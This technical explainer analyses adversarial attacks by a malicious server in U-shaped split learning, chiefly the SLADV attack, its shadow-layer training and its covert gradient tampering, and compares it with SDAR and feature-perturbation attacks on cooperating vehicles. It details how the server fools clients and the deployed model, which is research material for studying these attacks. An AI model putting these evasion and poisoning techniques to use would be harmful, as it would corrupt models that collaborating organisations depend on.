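# Adversarial attacks by an attacker who holds only the middle layers of a neural network

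## What an attacker in the middle of a network has and lacks

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the network misclassify it. In the usual example, an attacker changes a photograph by adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and the classifier assigns the photograph to a different class. The altered input is called an adversarial example. To find the pattern, the attacker normally calculates how the network's error changes with each pixel, a calculation that runs through every layer from last to first.

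In split learning, several organisations with private data (the clients) train one network together with a server that does most of the computing. In the U-shaped form, the clients keep the data, the labels, and the first and last layers, and the server runs only the layers between. *On the Robustness of Split Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces an attack called SLADV to test whether such a server could fool the finished model. This appears difficult because the error calculation starts and ends in layers that the server has never seen.

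### Perturbations and the gradient

Let F be the classifier, x an input with the correct label y, and δ the change that the attacker adds. An untargeted attack succeeds when F(x + δ) is any class other than y; a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong class. Either way the attacker works with the loss L, the number that training pushes down, which is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The untargeted attacker looks for

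maximum over δ of L(F(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on which norm measures δ. *Exploiting Edge Features for Transferable Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Machine Learning* (2025) gives the two common choices. The ∞-norm limits the change to each pixel separately. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 8/255 lets every pixel change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. The 2-norm limits the overall length of δ, so a large change to a few pixels may use as much of the budget as a slight change to thousands. The attacker also has to keep every pixel within its valid range, or the result is no longer an image.

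The input gradient ∇ₓL lists, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises when that pixel's value increases. The simplest attack under the ∞-norm uses it once:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL).

Every pixel moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the input, no other δ within the budget could do better. It is not linear, and so the iterated version, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes shorter steps of size β and computes a fresh gradient after each one:

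δ ← Clip_ε{δ + β · sign(∇ₓL(F(x + δ), y))}.

PGD takes several steps, clipping δ back to within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. The attacker therefore needs the gradient at a series of inputs, which it chooses as the attack proceeds.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture and all the weights, and so can compute these gradients exactly. A black-box attacker knows neither and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Such an attacker can instead train a surrogate model that behaves like the target, compute the perturbation on the surrogate with white-box methods, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. How well perturbations transfer depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target, and building a close surrogate takes a lot of data and training. Fan and colleagues describe the usual method as collecting a large labelled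 dataset with the same distribution as the target's training data, then training a whole network on it.

An attacker who holds only the middle layers has the exact weights of a large part of the target network but cannot compute exact input gradients, so it is neither a black-box nor a white-box attacker.

### The gradient in three pieces

The full model is a composition of three consecutive parts,

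F(x) = F3(F2(F1(x))).

F1 is the input layers, F2 the server layers and F3 the output layers. The input layers produce o1 = F1(x), and the server layers produce o2 = F2(o1); both are intermediate activations. *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) splits a network of n layers at two cut points, s and t. The client holds layers 1 to s and t + 1 to n, and the server holds layers s + 1 to t. Other papers, including *SecureSplit* (2026), call the three parts the head, backbone and tail.

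The chain rule splits the input gradient at the same two places:

∇ₓL = J1ᵀ J2ᵀ ∇L.

J1 is the Jacobian of F1 at x, the matrix that records how each component of o1 changes with each pixel. J2 is the Jacobian of F2 at o1. ∇L, without a subscript, is the gradient of the loss with respect to o2, and it accounts for the output layers, the loss function and the correct label. Backpropagation evaluates the product from right to left. It starts with ∇L and carries it back through the server layers and then the input layers to the pixels.

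Suppose the attacker holds only F2 and picks an image of its own. It lacks J1 because it does not know the input layers, and it lacks ∇L because it knows neither the output layers nor the set of classes. It also cannot evaluate J2, even though it knows every weight in F2, because F2 is nonlinear and J2 therefore depends on o1. For example, a common building block passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero, so o1 determines which units are active. To find o1, the attacker would have to run the image through F1.

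Whether an input perturbation raises or lowers the loss can depend on the first layers, F1. Suppose the input has two pixels and the loss gradient at o1 is (1, −1). If F1 passes the pixels through unchanged, the best one-step perturbation is (+ε, −ε), which raises the loss by 2ε. If F1 swaps the two pixels, the same perturbation lowers the loss by 2ε, so an attacker who guesses the wrong F1 makes the classifier more confident. *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (2021), a study of attacks on the feature maps that cooperating machines send one another, points out that a permutation of feature channels carries the same information but has a different distribution. Two networks trained separately on the same task may easily differ in this way, so a stock set of first layers cannot be relied on to work unmodified with another network's F2.

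The attacker handles the missing input layers and the missing output layers differently. To replace the input layers, it needs a function that it can run and differentiate. In split learning, the clients send it o1 in every round, so it can train shadow input layers to imitate F1. One good imitation supplies both J1 and the missing o1. Fan and colleagues considered adding shadow output layers too, but rejected the idea because the server has no labels for its own images, and even if it did, its classes might differ from the target's. Instead of using the loss, their attacker looks for a perturbation that moves o2 away from its original value, a method known as feature displacement.

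These remedies also fail in different ways. If the attacker imitates F1 poorly, the perturbation does not move the target's o2 as planned. Even with a good imitation, o2 may move in a direction that has little effect on F3's output, leaving the predicted class unchanged.

### One round of U-shaped split learning

*Split Learning for collaborative deep learning in healthcare* (2019) credits split learning to Gupta and Raskar in 2018 and illustrates the U-shaped version with three hospitals that train a joint model without sharing raw data or labels. In the simpler "vanilla" version, the client keeps only the first layers and the server runs the rest, including the classifier, so the server has to see the labels. In the U-shaped version, the client also keeps the last few layers, which hides the labels from the server but requires a second exchange in each direction. One batch is processed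 as follows, with F1, F2 and F3 as above.

| Who | Computation | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Draws a batch (x, y) from its own data and computes o1 = F1(x) | o1, to the server |
| Server | Computes o2 = F2(o1) | o2, to the client |
| Client | Computes the prediction F3(o2), the loss against y and the gradients for F3 | ∇L, the loss gradient at o2, to the server |
| Server | Computes the gradients for F2, and J2ᵀ∇L, the loss gradient at o1 | J2ᵀ∇L, to the client |
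| Client | Carries J2ᵀ∇L back through F1 to get the gradients for F1 | None |

Both sides then update the weights they hold. If there are several clients, they take turns training the same server layers. *LightSplit* (2026) also describes a collaborative version in which the clients pass one another the weights of their input and output layers, so that each benefits from the others' training.

Judging by the table, the server has more information than the chain-rule analysis suggested. In every training round it receives the real o1 and ∇L for the clients' images and multiplies J2ᵀ by ∇L, so it has two of the three factors for those images. It can compute which direction o1 would have to move to raise the loss on a client's image, but it cannot see the image, and without J1 it cannot convert that direction into a change of pixels. For an image of its own, it has no ∇L. *A Taxonomy of Attacks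 and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) notes that the gradients the server receives also belong to a model that changes with each update, and that they stop when training ends.

The server can still keep what it received. It can also steer the training of the clients' input layers, F1, by adding its own term to J2ᵀ∇L, because the clients update F1 with whatever gradient the server returns.

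### The threat model of Fan and colleagues

Fan and colleagues assume a malicious server that carries out an untargeted attack to make the deployed model give false, or at least less confident, predictions on given samples. As an example of a motive, they note that someone able to manipulate a medical diagnosis system could fraudulently obtain subsidies or insurance compensation.

Fan and colleagues assume that this server knows little. It sees the outputs of the input layers but does not know the architecture or weights of either part that the clients keep. From the structure of its own layers it may infer that the model classifies images, but not that the classes are, say, cats and dogs. It therefore does not know which pictures to collect for a surrogate, whereas an ordinary transfer attacker who knows the classes can collect pictures of cats and dogs. The server does have a few hundred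 to a few thousand unlabeled images of its own, which may not resemble the clients' data.

Fan and colleagues let the server modify the inputs and outputs of its own layers arbitrarily, and use the activations it receives to train a surrogate while the target model is still in training. SLADV adds a term to the returned gradient that draws the clients' input layers and the server's imitation together. The server must avoid any breach of the training rules that clients would easily notice. Fan and colleagues argue that clients cannot detect the tampering just by looking at the returned gradients, which is plausible because a client that does not hold F2 cannot recompute the correct gradient for comparison. But they do not test this against a client that actively looks for tampering, for instance by monitoring how well the shared model is learning.

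After training, the server gives F2 to the clients, who join the three parts into a complete model and deploy it. The server keeps an exact copy of F2, but it no longer runs the step between F1 and F3, so it has no access to the deployed model's activations. It can attack only by altering an image before it enters the model, and the altered image must then pass through F1, which the server does not have.

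### When the server stays in the loop

The handover is an assumption that differs from the usual description of split learning. In *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, Khan and Michalas (2025) describe the client and server as still cooperating at inference to make predictions, but without gradients or updates. Fan and colleagues' arrangement is slightly at odds with the common reason for using split learning, which is that clients have too little computing power for the whole network. Clients may still be able to run the whole network once it is trained, however, since running a model takes far less computation than training it.

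A server that still runs F2 at inference can attack more easily. It receives o1 for each real query and can send back any o2. It needs neither J1 nor shadow layers, and it doesn't have to make its changes hard to see, as it would with a picture, because nobody looks at activations. Shabbir and colleagues describe a related technique from research on backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model), in which an autoencoder between the client's cut layer and the server's layers rewrites incoming activations in real time.

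An attacker does not need to run the server to alter activations. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (Yousefi and Debroy, 2026) studies an attacker who alters features while a device is sending them to an edge server. In a preliminary measurement, Yousefi and Debroy injected random impulsive noise into the activations at layer 20 of VGG19, an image classifier, on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. Accuracy fell by 0.57 percentage points when 30% of the samples were noisy, a level they call severe, and by 8.29 points when half were noisy, which they call extreme. These averages include the untouched samples, so the effect on a noisy sample is greater. Even so, a classifier can tolerate a good deal of undirected disturbance in its middle layers, and an attacker with a limit on the size of the change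 still has to know which direction to push the activations. Direct access to the activations lets the attacker change them without going through the earlier layers, but it does not provide the gradient of the loss, ∇L, which would give that direction.

The surveys blur this distinction. Shabbir and colleagues cite SLADV for the untargeted attack, which they write as a perturbation added to the intermediate representation, but SLADV adds the perturbation to the input image and only measures its effect on the representation. Khan and Michalas list SLADV under poisoning, as an attack in which the server modifies model updates, and again under backdoors. The server does tamper with updates, but it does so to make its imitation of F1 more faithful. The misclassification comes later, from perturbed images, without a hidden trigger.

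### Other partial views of a network

Like split learning, edge-cloud inference (also called split inference) can leave an attacker with part of a model. A small device runs the first layers of a trained network and a remote computer runs the rest. *Edge-Only Universal Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Learning* (2024) considers an attacker who knows the device's layers but nothing about the cloud's. This attacker has J1 exactly and can compute the activations for any image. *Exploiting Edge Features* assumes an attacker who holds no layers but intercepts the activations sent from device to cloud and uses them to train a surrogate.

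Hardware enclaves can also give an attacker a partial view of a network. An enclave is a protected area of a processor whose contents the device's owner cannot read. Enclaves are small and slow for this kind of work, so designers often shield some layers and leave the rest exposed on the graphics processor. Most of these designs aim to prevent theft of weights or training data, and *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) found the existing ones vulnerable to such attacks. *Pelta* (Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni, 2023) instead used an enclave to defend against adversarial examples in federated learning, where every participant receives a copy of the whole model. It hides the model's first layers. For ResNets, a family of image classifiers, *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (2023) lists these as the first convolution, batch normalisation and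 activation function. The attacker can still backpropagate the loss to the first exposed layer, which gives the counterpart of J2ᵀ∇L, but cannot continue back to the input without J1.

Queyrut and colleagues add that hiding only a middle layer would be useless in their setting. The device has to propagate correct gradients through the hidden layer for training to work, so the attacker can read them on the exposed side nearer the input. In U-shaped split learning, by contrast, the server can read the gradients on both sides of its own layers, but it has never seen the part of the network between those layers and the pixels.

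## How shadow input layers are trained during split learning

In SLADV's first stage, which Fan and colleagues call shadow model training, the server builds an imitation of F1 while the clients are still training the real model. This imitation, the shadow input layers, is a small network F1′ whose output has the same shape as o1. The server knows that shape because it receives o1 in every round.

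### One training round under attack

The attack adds a little work on the server's side to the usual round of U-shaped split learning:

1. The client sends o1 to the server, and the server returns o2, as in an honest round.
2. The server draws images x′ from its own collection, runs them through the shadow layers and computes the similarity loss L_sim = ‖F1′(x′) − o1‖, the Euclidean distance between the two sets of activations.
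3. The client sends ∇L to the server.
4. The server computes g1 = J2ᵀ∇L, the gradient that the client expects, and g2, the gradient of L_sim with respect to o1.
5. The server returns g1 + αg2 to the client.
6. The client updates F3 with the ordinary gradient and F1 with the altered one. The server updates F2 with the ordinary gradient and F1′ with the gradient of L_sim.

α sets the strength of the tampering. It multiplies only the term that the client receives, so the shadow layers learn at the same rate whatever its value. When α is above zero, L_sim changes both networks. The server moves the shadow layers' output towards o1, and the clients unknowingly change F1 so that o1 moves towards the shadow layers' output.

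Because the distance in L_sim is not squared, its gradient has a simple form:

g2 = (o1 − F1′(x′)) / ‖o1 − F1′(x′)‖.

This vector always has length 1, however far apart the two sets of activations are, so α is the length of the vector that the server adds. The honest part, g1, normally shrinks as the model learns to classify the training images, but the added part does not, so it becomes larger relative to g1 towards the end of training.

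In the main experiments, ten clients and a server train ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The clients hold the first two layers and the last one, and the server holds the fifteen in between. The clients share 40,000 training images equally and train for 3,000 iterations. The shadow part consists of two plain convolutional layers with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The real F1 also has two layers, although under the threat model the server does not know this.

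Fan and colleagues considered comparing the two networks one stage later, by matching F2(F1′(x′)) to o2. They rejected this because early layers of an image classifier respond to general features, such as edges, while later layers respond to features specific to the training data. The server's images may look nothing like the clients', so forcing the later features to match could ruin the shared model. They cite their experiments in support, but this evidence is indirect because they vary the depth of the input layers and report no run that aligns o2.

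### Why the server trains no shadow output layers

Fan and colleagues ruled out shadow output layers because the server has neither labels for its own images nor knowledge of the target's classes. This is a good reason not to train output layers on the server's own images, but the server still has some information about F3. For every client image, it has o2 and ∇L, the gradient that F3 and the hidden label produce at that o2. *Gradient Mirage* (2026) considers the split training of language models with a server that follows the protocol but logs all the activations and gradients it receives. The server later uses these logs to reconstruct the clients' private text, for example by searching for text whose gradients match the logged ones. Unlike the server in SLADV, it has partial knowledge of the clients' layers, since the weights from which training starts are often public.

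Even without such knowledge, the gradients reveal something about the output layers. Suppose F3 is a single linear layer with weight matrix W, followed by the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, and suppose the clients use the standard cross-entropy loss. For one image,

∇L = Wᵀ(p − e),

where p is the list of predicted probabilities and e has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The entries of p − e add up to zero. With ten classes, all the gradients therefore lie in a space of at most nine dimensions, although o2 has hundreds. A server that collected gradients late in training, when W changes little, could estimate this space without a single label. It would learn roughly how many classes there are and which changes to o2 affect the prediction at all. It could also try to fit shadow output layers to its pairs of o2 and ∇L. Fan and colleagues do not try this, so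 their attack leaves some of the server's information unused.

### The two images are different

In knowledge distillation, engineers train one network to copy another, normally by giving both the same input and comparing the outputs. The server cannot do this because it has o1 but not the image x that produced it, and it has x′ but not F1(x′). SLADV therefore compares the shadow layers' output for one image with the clients' output for another. The algorithm does not match the images, so the client's may show a truck while the server's shows a frog. Even in the runs where the server's images come from CIFAR-10, Fan and colleagues take them from the part of the collection that the clients do not train on.

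They do not analyse how this mismatch affects the shadow layers, so the argument that follows is an independent analysis.

Suppose that the loss is the squared distance and that the server draws x′ independently of the client's x. Hold F1 fixed and let m be the mean of o1 over the clients' images. Then

E‖F1′(x′) − o1‖² = E‖F1′(x′) − m‖² + E‖o1 − m‖²,

where E denotes the average over all pairs of images. To derive this, write the difference on the left as (F1′(x′) − m) − (o1 − m) and expand the square. The cross term vanishes because the two draws are independent and o1 − m averages to zero. The shadow layers have no influence on the last term. The term before it is never negative, and it reaches zero only if F1′(x′) = m for every x′. The best possible shadow layers therefore ignore their input and always output the mean activation.

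This loss is a poor measure of how well a shadow layer imitates F1. Suppose o1 is a single number that takes the values 0, 2 and 4 equally often, and the server's images would produce the same three values equally often if run through F1. A perfect copy of F1 has an average squared loss of 5.33, because most pairs combine images with different values. A shadow layer that outputs 2 for every image has an average squared loss of 2.67, so training that minimises the loss would move away from the perfect copy.

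The same averaging occurs in image restoration. *Noise2Noise* (Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues, 2018) explains that a network trained with a squared loss learns to output the average of all plausible targets for its input, which is why networks that enlarge photographs tend to produce blurred edges. The paper uses this effect to train a network to clean up noisy photographs with only other noisy photographs as targets, because the noise averages out and leaves the clean image. In SLADV, the average target is the same for every x′, so the averaging removes all the information about how F1 responds to an image.

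SLADV uses the distance rather than its square, but this changes little. The best output for each x′ is then the point with the smallest average distance to the clients' activations, a kind of median, which is also the same for every x′. In the example, the constant output 2 has an average distance of 1.33, while the perfect copy has 1.78.

A shadow layer that gives the same output for every image would be useless to the attacker, because its Jacobian is zero and backpropagation through it always returns a zero gradient.

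When α is above zero, the clients also respond to the similarity loss. Let m′ be the mean output of the shadow layers, and let V′ and V be the variances of the shadow layers' and the clients' outputs. For independent draws, the average squared loss is

‖m′ − m‖² + V′ + V.

The server's updates to F1′ reduce the variance V′ and the gap between the means. The added gradient makes the clients reduce their own variance V and the same gap. Only the gap between the means depends on both networks, and closing it does not make F1′ a copy of F1. For example, a channel that responds to horizontal edges and one that responds to vertical edges may have the same average over a large set of photographs.

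### What may keep the shadow layers from collapsing

The derivation describes the best solution, which training may never reach. The shadow layers start with random weights, so they respond to their input at first, and 3,000 iterations may be too few to remove that response. The mismatched targets also make each update noisy, but results from Lehtinen and colleagues give a reason to doubt that noise alone prevents the collapse. When they added independent noise to every pixel of their training targets, their network learned as fast as it did with clean targets, because the noise in the weight updates averaged out over the many pixels of each image. Noise correlated between neighbouring pixels slowed training but hardly changed the final quality. The error in SLADV's targets is the difference between two whole images, so it is heavily correlated and may delay the collapse.

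The design of the shadow layers may matter more. A skip connection carries the input forward, so the output could become constant only if the convolutional layers learned to cancel that input. A final normalisation layer that rescaled each channel to a fixed variance would prevent a constant output. Fan and colleagues mention skip connections in the shadow layers but not normalisation.

Because the supply of images is limited, the shadow layers can also learn a slightly different output for a particular x′ if it happens to be paired with unusual activations more often than other images are. This difference is due to chance and is unrelated to F1(x′).

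The clients' layers are less likely to collapse than the shadow layers, which have no second loss to counter the pull towards a lower V. For the clients' layers, the ordinary training loss counters it by pushing them to keep the information that separates the classes.

The variance of F1′ over the server's images would show how far the shadow layers collapsed, as would the distance between F1 and F1′ on the same images. An experimenter who controls both sides can easily compute these measurements, but Fan and colleagues report only how well the finished attack works.

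### Watching compared with tampering

The experiment with different values of α provides some indirect evidence. At α = 0, the server still trains its shadow layers on the activations it receives, but it returns the correct gradient, so the clients train exactly as they would with an honest server. At any higher value, it tampers with the gradient. Fan and colleagues gave the server 4,096 images, drawn in separate runs from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The target was always a CIFAR-10 classifier. The accuracy drop is the classifier's accuracy on clean test images minus its accuracy on perturbed ones, in percentage points. The last two columns give the averages of the four results.

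| α | Accuracy drop, server has CIFAR-10 images | Clean accuracy (%), server has CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy drop, average of four collections | Clean accuracy (%), average of four collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.58 | 81.25 | 13.35 | 80.89 |
| 0.01 | 16.77 | 80.58 | 18.20 | 81.22 |
| 0.1 | 21.33 | 80.25 | 23.60 | 79.69 |
| 1 | 29.86 | 78.12 | 31.92 | 78.20 |
| 10 | 30.52 | 76.34 | 33.17 | 76.34 |
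| 100 | 31.08 | 75.67 | 34.82 | 76.06 |

With CIFAR-10 images, a server that only observes causes a drop of 12.58 points, and one that tampers at the default setting, α = 1, causes a drop of 29.86 points. Tampering therefore accounts for 17.28 points, more than half of the drop, and its share is similar for the other three datasets. Raising α from 1 to 100 increases the drop by only 1.22 points with CIFAR-10 images and lowers clean accuracy by another 2.45 points.

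At α = 0, the server's images cannot affect the clients' training, so the four clean accuracies should differ only by chance. They range from 80.36% to 81.47%. At α = 1, all four lie between 78.01% and 78.45%, so the loss of two to three points is probably real. At α = 0.01, the average clean accuracy is no lower than without tampering, but the average drop under attack is almost five points larger. A server could therefore strengthen its attack unnoticed by tampering without a visible loss of clean accuracy, although Fan and colleagues do not report repeated runs for any setting.

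Attacks that aim to steal data show a similar gap between passive attacks, which only observe training, and active ones, which tamper with it. Khan and Michalas describe an earlier active attack, FSHA, in which a malicious server gradually forces the features of the client's model to align with those of a dataset the server controls, then reconstructs the client's data. According to *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, earlier passive attacks reconstructed images hardly comparable to FSHA's, even though researchers often tested them on unusually vulnerable models, with shallow and very wide client layers.

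It is less clear why tampering helps SLADV. Fan and colleagues take the larger drop as evidence that the shadow layers have become more similar to F1. But the added gradient also changes the target model. It pushes the clients to reduce the variance of o1, which leaves F2 less variation for telling images apart and may make the model easier to fool with any perturbation. The fall in clean accuracy fits this explanation. One could test it by using perturbations from an unrelated surrogate model to attack models trained at α = 0 and α = 1. If the perturbations worked much better at α = 1, the tampering would have weakened the target and not just improved the imitation.

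The drop of 12.58 points at α = 0 is also hard to interpret. It suggests that the shadow layers did not collapse completely, since a constant layer gives no gradient to follow, but it does not show that they learned to imitate F1. Convolutional layers with random weights also respond to edges and textures, and a gradient through them might already disturb the target. The perturbation is also large, since each pixel may change by 0.3, more than nine times the common budget of 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Fan and colleagues did not compare the result with untrained shadow layers or with random noise of the same size, so it is unknown how much of the drop depends on what the server learned by watching.

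### From close outputs to close gradients

Even if training brought the outputs of F1′ close to those of F1 despite the mismatched images, the attack would also need similar gradients. The attacker chooses δ using the Jacobian of the shadow layers, but in the real model δ moves o2 by approximately J2J1δ. Fan and colleagues note that this movement resembles the planned one if the gradients through the real layers have a similar direction to those through the surrogate. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees this in advance, so they include L_sim to align the gradients and offer a mathematical argument that it does.

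The argument starts with a case that is certainly true: if F1 and F1′ give the same output for every possible input, they also have the same gradients. It then allows the outputs to differ by at most d on any input. To estimate each gradient, Fan and colleagues take a small step δ and divide the change in the output by the length of the step. The two networks' outputs differ by at most d at the start of the step and at most d at the end, so they conclude that

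‖∇F1(x) − ∇F1′(x)‖ ≤ 2d/‖δ‖.

The bound grows as the step gets shorter, because the step length is in the denominator. If d is 0.01, a step of length 0.1 gives a bound of 0.2, but a step of 0.001 gives a bound of 20. The change over a step reliably estimates the gradient only when the step is very short, and the bound is then too large to be useful. A longer step gives a smaller bound, but it limits the difference between average slopes over the whole step, and the gradients at x itself may be much further apart. A single step also tests only one direction, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values that the attacker can change.

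Two functions of one variable show what can go wrong:

f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x).

Suppose f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x). Their values never differ by more than 0.01. The slope of f is 1 everywhere, but the slope of g is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which ranges from −9 to 11. At x = 0.00314, the slope of g is about −9, so an attacker who used it to increase f would move x in the wrong direction. The average slopes of f and g over a step of 0.1 differ by at most 0.2, but their slopes at this point differ by about 10.

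The argument needs an additional condition that rules out such rapid wiggles. Let h be the difference between the two functions, and suppose that the slope of h changes at a rate of at most M. Over a step of length t, the change in h then differs from t times its slope by at most Mt²/2. Since h lies between −d and d, its slope satisfies

|h′(x)| ≤ 2d/t + Mt/2.

The second term is the error that the original argument leaves out. The right-hand side is smallest at t = 2√(d/M), which gives

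|h′(x)| ≤ 2√(dM).

This classical inequality goes back to the mathematician Edmund Landau. With M = 1 and d = 0.01, the slopes differ by at most 0.2, and the bound falls to zero as d does. In the sine example, M is 10,000 and the bound is 20, which is above the actual difference of 10. The same reasoning applies to networks with many inputs and outputs if M limits how fast the Jacobian of the difference changes in every direction, and if the range of valid pixel values leaves room for a step of the required length.

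Many image classifiers do not meet this condition exactly because they use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its slope jumps at zero, so no finite M exists for a network that contains it. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) proves that for any finite set of inputs, and any choice of output values and gradients at those inputs, some ReLU network has exactly those values and gradients. Perfect agreement between F1 and F1′ on 4,096 images, or on any other finite number, would therefore not by itself determine the gradients at those images.

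The proof shows that such networks exist, but not that training two small convolutional layers would produce one. In practice, training may well favour smoother functions. Czarnecki and colleagues also prove a result that helps the attacker: if a series of smooth networks approximates a smooth function ever more closely everywhere, their gradients cannot converge to a wrong gradient. But the gradients may not converge at all, for example when the networks differ from the function by wiggles that become ever smaller and faster.

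Researchers who want a copy with the right gradients therefore often train it to match them. *Improved knowledge distillation by utilizing backward pass knowledge in neural networks* (2023) points out that ordinary distillation matches a student network to its teacher's values at the training samples but not to the teacher's gradients. Sobolev training trains the copy to match the original's derivatives as well as its outputs. Czarnecki and colleagues tried this on seven standard test functions and found a lower test error on six, with the most benefit when training data was scarce. The exception was a very bumpy function, for which a small sample of derivatives was misleading. The server in split learning cannot use this method on F1 because it would need J1, which it is trying to estimate.

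Part of the original argument holds without any smoothness condition. If the outputs of F1 and F1′ differ by at most d on both the clean and the perturbed image, the changes that δ causes in the two outputs differ by at most 2d, whatever the size of δ. So if the shadow layers' output moves by much more than 2d, the real o1 must move in a similar direction. With a large perturbation, this may matter more to the attacker than the gradient at the starting point.

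Even this weaker guarantee depends on d, which compares F1 and F1′ on the same image, whereas L_sim compares them on different images. A layer with a lower L_sim can therefore have a higher d. In the example with activations of 0, 2 and 4, the constant layer has a lower similarity loss than the perfect copy, but its d is 2 and the copy's is 0. To measure d, the server would need F1's output for at least some images that it can see, and the clients in this threat model never provide an image together with its output.

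## Other ways to imitate hidden first layers

SLADV's similarity loss pulls each shadow activation towards a real activation from a different picture, so the shadow layers can minimise it by producing the same output for every picture. An attacker with unpaired pictures can avoid this by comparing whole collections of activations, which is called distribution matching. The attacker trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the target's activations from those of the shadow layers, and trains the shadow layers to make the discriminator fail.

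In the earlier example, F1 outputs 0, 2 and 4 equally often. If the shadow layer always outputs 2, and the discriminator sees equal numbers of real and imitated activations, it can be right five times out of six by calling every 2 an imitation and everything else real. If the shadow layer is a perfect copy of F1, no discriminator can do better than chance. Training against the discriminator therefore favours the copy, whereas the distance loss favoured the constant output.

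F1′ can produce the same collection of outputs as F1 and still behave differently on a given picture. A shadow layer that outputs 4 − F1(x), for example, also produces 0, 2 and 4 equally often, so no discriminator can distinguish it from F1, but its gradient points in the opposite direction. The attacker needs more information to rule out such solutions.

### Aligning a surrogate with intercepted messages

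In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu and colleagues used distribution matching against groups of drones and self-driving vehicles that detect objects together. Each agent runs an encoder E on its sensor data and sends the resulting feature map to the others. The receiving agent combines the maps and locates objects with a second network, R. A malicious agent adds a perturbation to the feature map it sends, changing each value by at most 0.1.

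In the transfer experiments, the attacker does not have the weights of E or R, so it trains surrogates E′ and R′ with the same architecture and labelled dataset as the victim's networks. These conditions favour the attacker, but a perturbation computed on R′ still hardly affects R, because separately trained encoders represent the same scene differently and R′ has learned to process only the output of E′.

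The attacker can fix this by intercepting the victim's messages. It sees E(x) but not the sensor data x, so it cannot train E′ on matched pairs. Instead, it adds a discriminator D and trains the three networks on

L_task + β[log D(E(x)) + log(1 − D(E′(x′)))],

where x′ is the attacker's own data, L_task is the ordinary detection loss and β is 0.01. D tries to maximise this quantity, and E′ and R′ try to minimise it. This is a form of domain adaptation, a family of methods for making data from two sources look alike to a network.

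The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 for detection quality, with two agents of which one is malicious.

| Attack | Drones | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.28 | 82.19 |
| Ordinary transfer | 66.21 | 81.31 |
| Transfer after alignment | 42.59 | 72.45 |
| White-box | 0.37 | 7.55 |

Alignment makes an otherwise useless attack moderately effective, with about 36% of the reduction achieved by the white-box attack for the drones and 13% for the vehicles. The two-agent case is also the easiest for the attacker, because each additional honest agent dilutes the malicious message. With six vehicles, even the white-box attack leaves a score of 76.18.

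This attack perturbs features rather than inputs, so its gradient passes through R′ but not E′. The surrogate encoder matters only during training, when it helps R′ learn to process messages in the victim's format. By contrast, a server in split learning holds the real F2 and needs the encoder's Jacobian. The experiment shows that unpaired matching can align two networks' features, but it does not test whether E′ responds to a changed input as E does.

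### Training through the server's own layers

The server has F2, which gives it information that Tu's attacker lacks. F2 was trained on the output of F1, so a shadow layer that works well with F2 must produce similar output. *PCAT* (Gao and Zhang, 2023) uses this idea in an attack. The server trains a "pseudo-client", a stand-in for the client's layers, and otherwise follows the protocol.

*Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Zhu et al.) describes the same basic design and extends it into an attack called SDAR. In the basic version, the server has its own labelled images from the same domain as the clients' data. After each honest training round, it runs a batch of these images through F1′ and then F2, computes the classification loss and updates F1′ while F2 stays frozen. Freezing F2 keeps the server within the protocol and forces F1′ to adapt to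 F2.

This rules out the reversed layer in the example, since F2 would not work correctly on its output. F1′ can still vary a good deal, though, because F2 discards information and maps many different activations to the same class. When Zhu and colleagues tried the basic version, the classification loss on the server's images fell about as low as the clients' own loss, but F1′ did not learn the same features as F1.

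They detected this with a decoder, a network that the server trains to turn the output of F1′ back into pictures. The decoder reconstructed the server's images well but failed on the clients' real activations. SDAR therefore adds a discriminator, so that the shadow layers minimise

classification loss − λ log D(F1′(x′)),

with λ between 0.02 and 0.04 in the main settings. A second discriminator, with a far smaller weight, pushes the decoder towards realistic pictures.

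The reconstruction error is indirect evidence of how closely F1′ imitates F1. Zhu and colleagues report it as a mean squared error on pixel values between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10 pixels have a variance of about 0.06, so a plain grey picture would have an error of about 0.06. In their hardest standard setting, where the client holds the first 15 layers of a 20-layer ResNet, SDAR's error in vanilla split learning is 0.0212. Removing the discriminator on the shadow layers raises the error to 0.0579, while removing the one on the decoder raises it only to 0.0234. Matching the distribution of activations therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement over a grey picture.

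#### The U-shaped version

In U-shaped split learning, the server lacks the output layers it needs to compute the classification loss, so SDAR also trains a shadow version of them, F3′. It updates F1′ and F3′ together on the server's labelled images, with F2 frozen between them. F3′ easily memorises these images, and training then no longer pushes F1′ to resemble F1. To prevent this, the server replaces each label with a random one at a probability of 10% to 40%, depending on the dataset and network. Without this step, the accuracy of the inferred labels dropped sharply, in the worst case to nearly zero.

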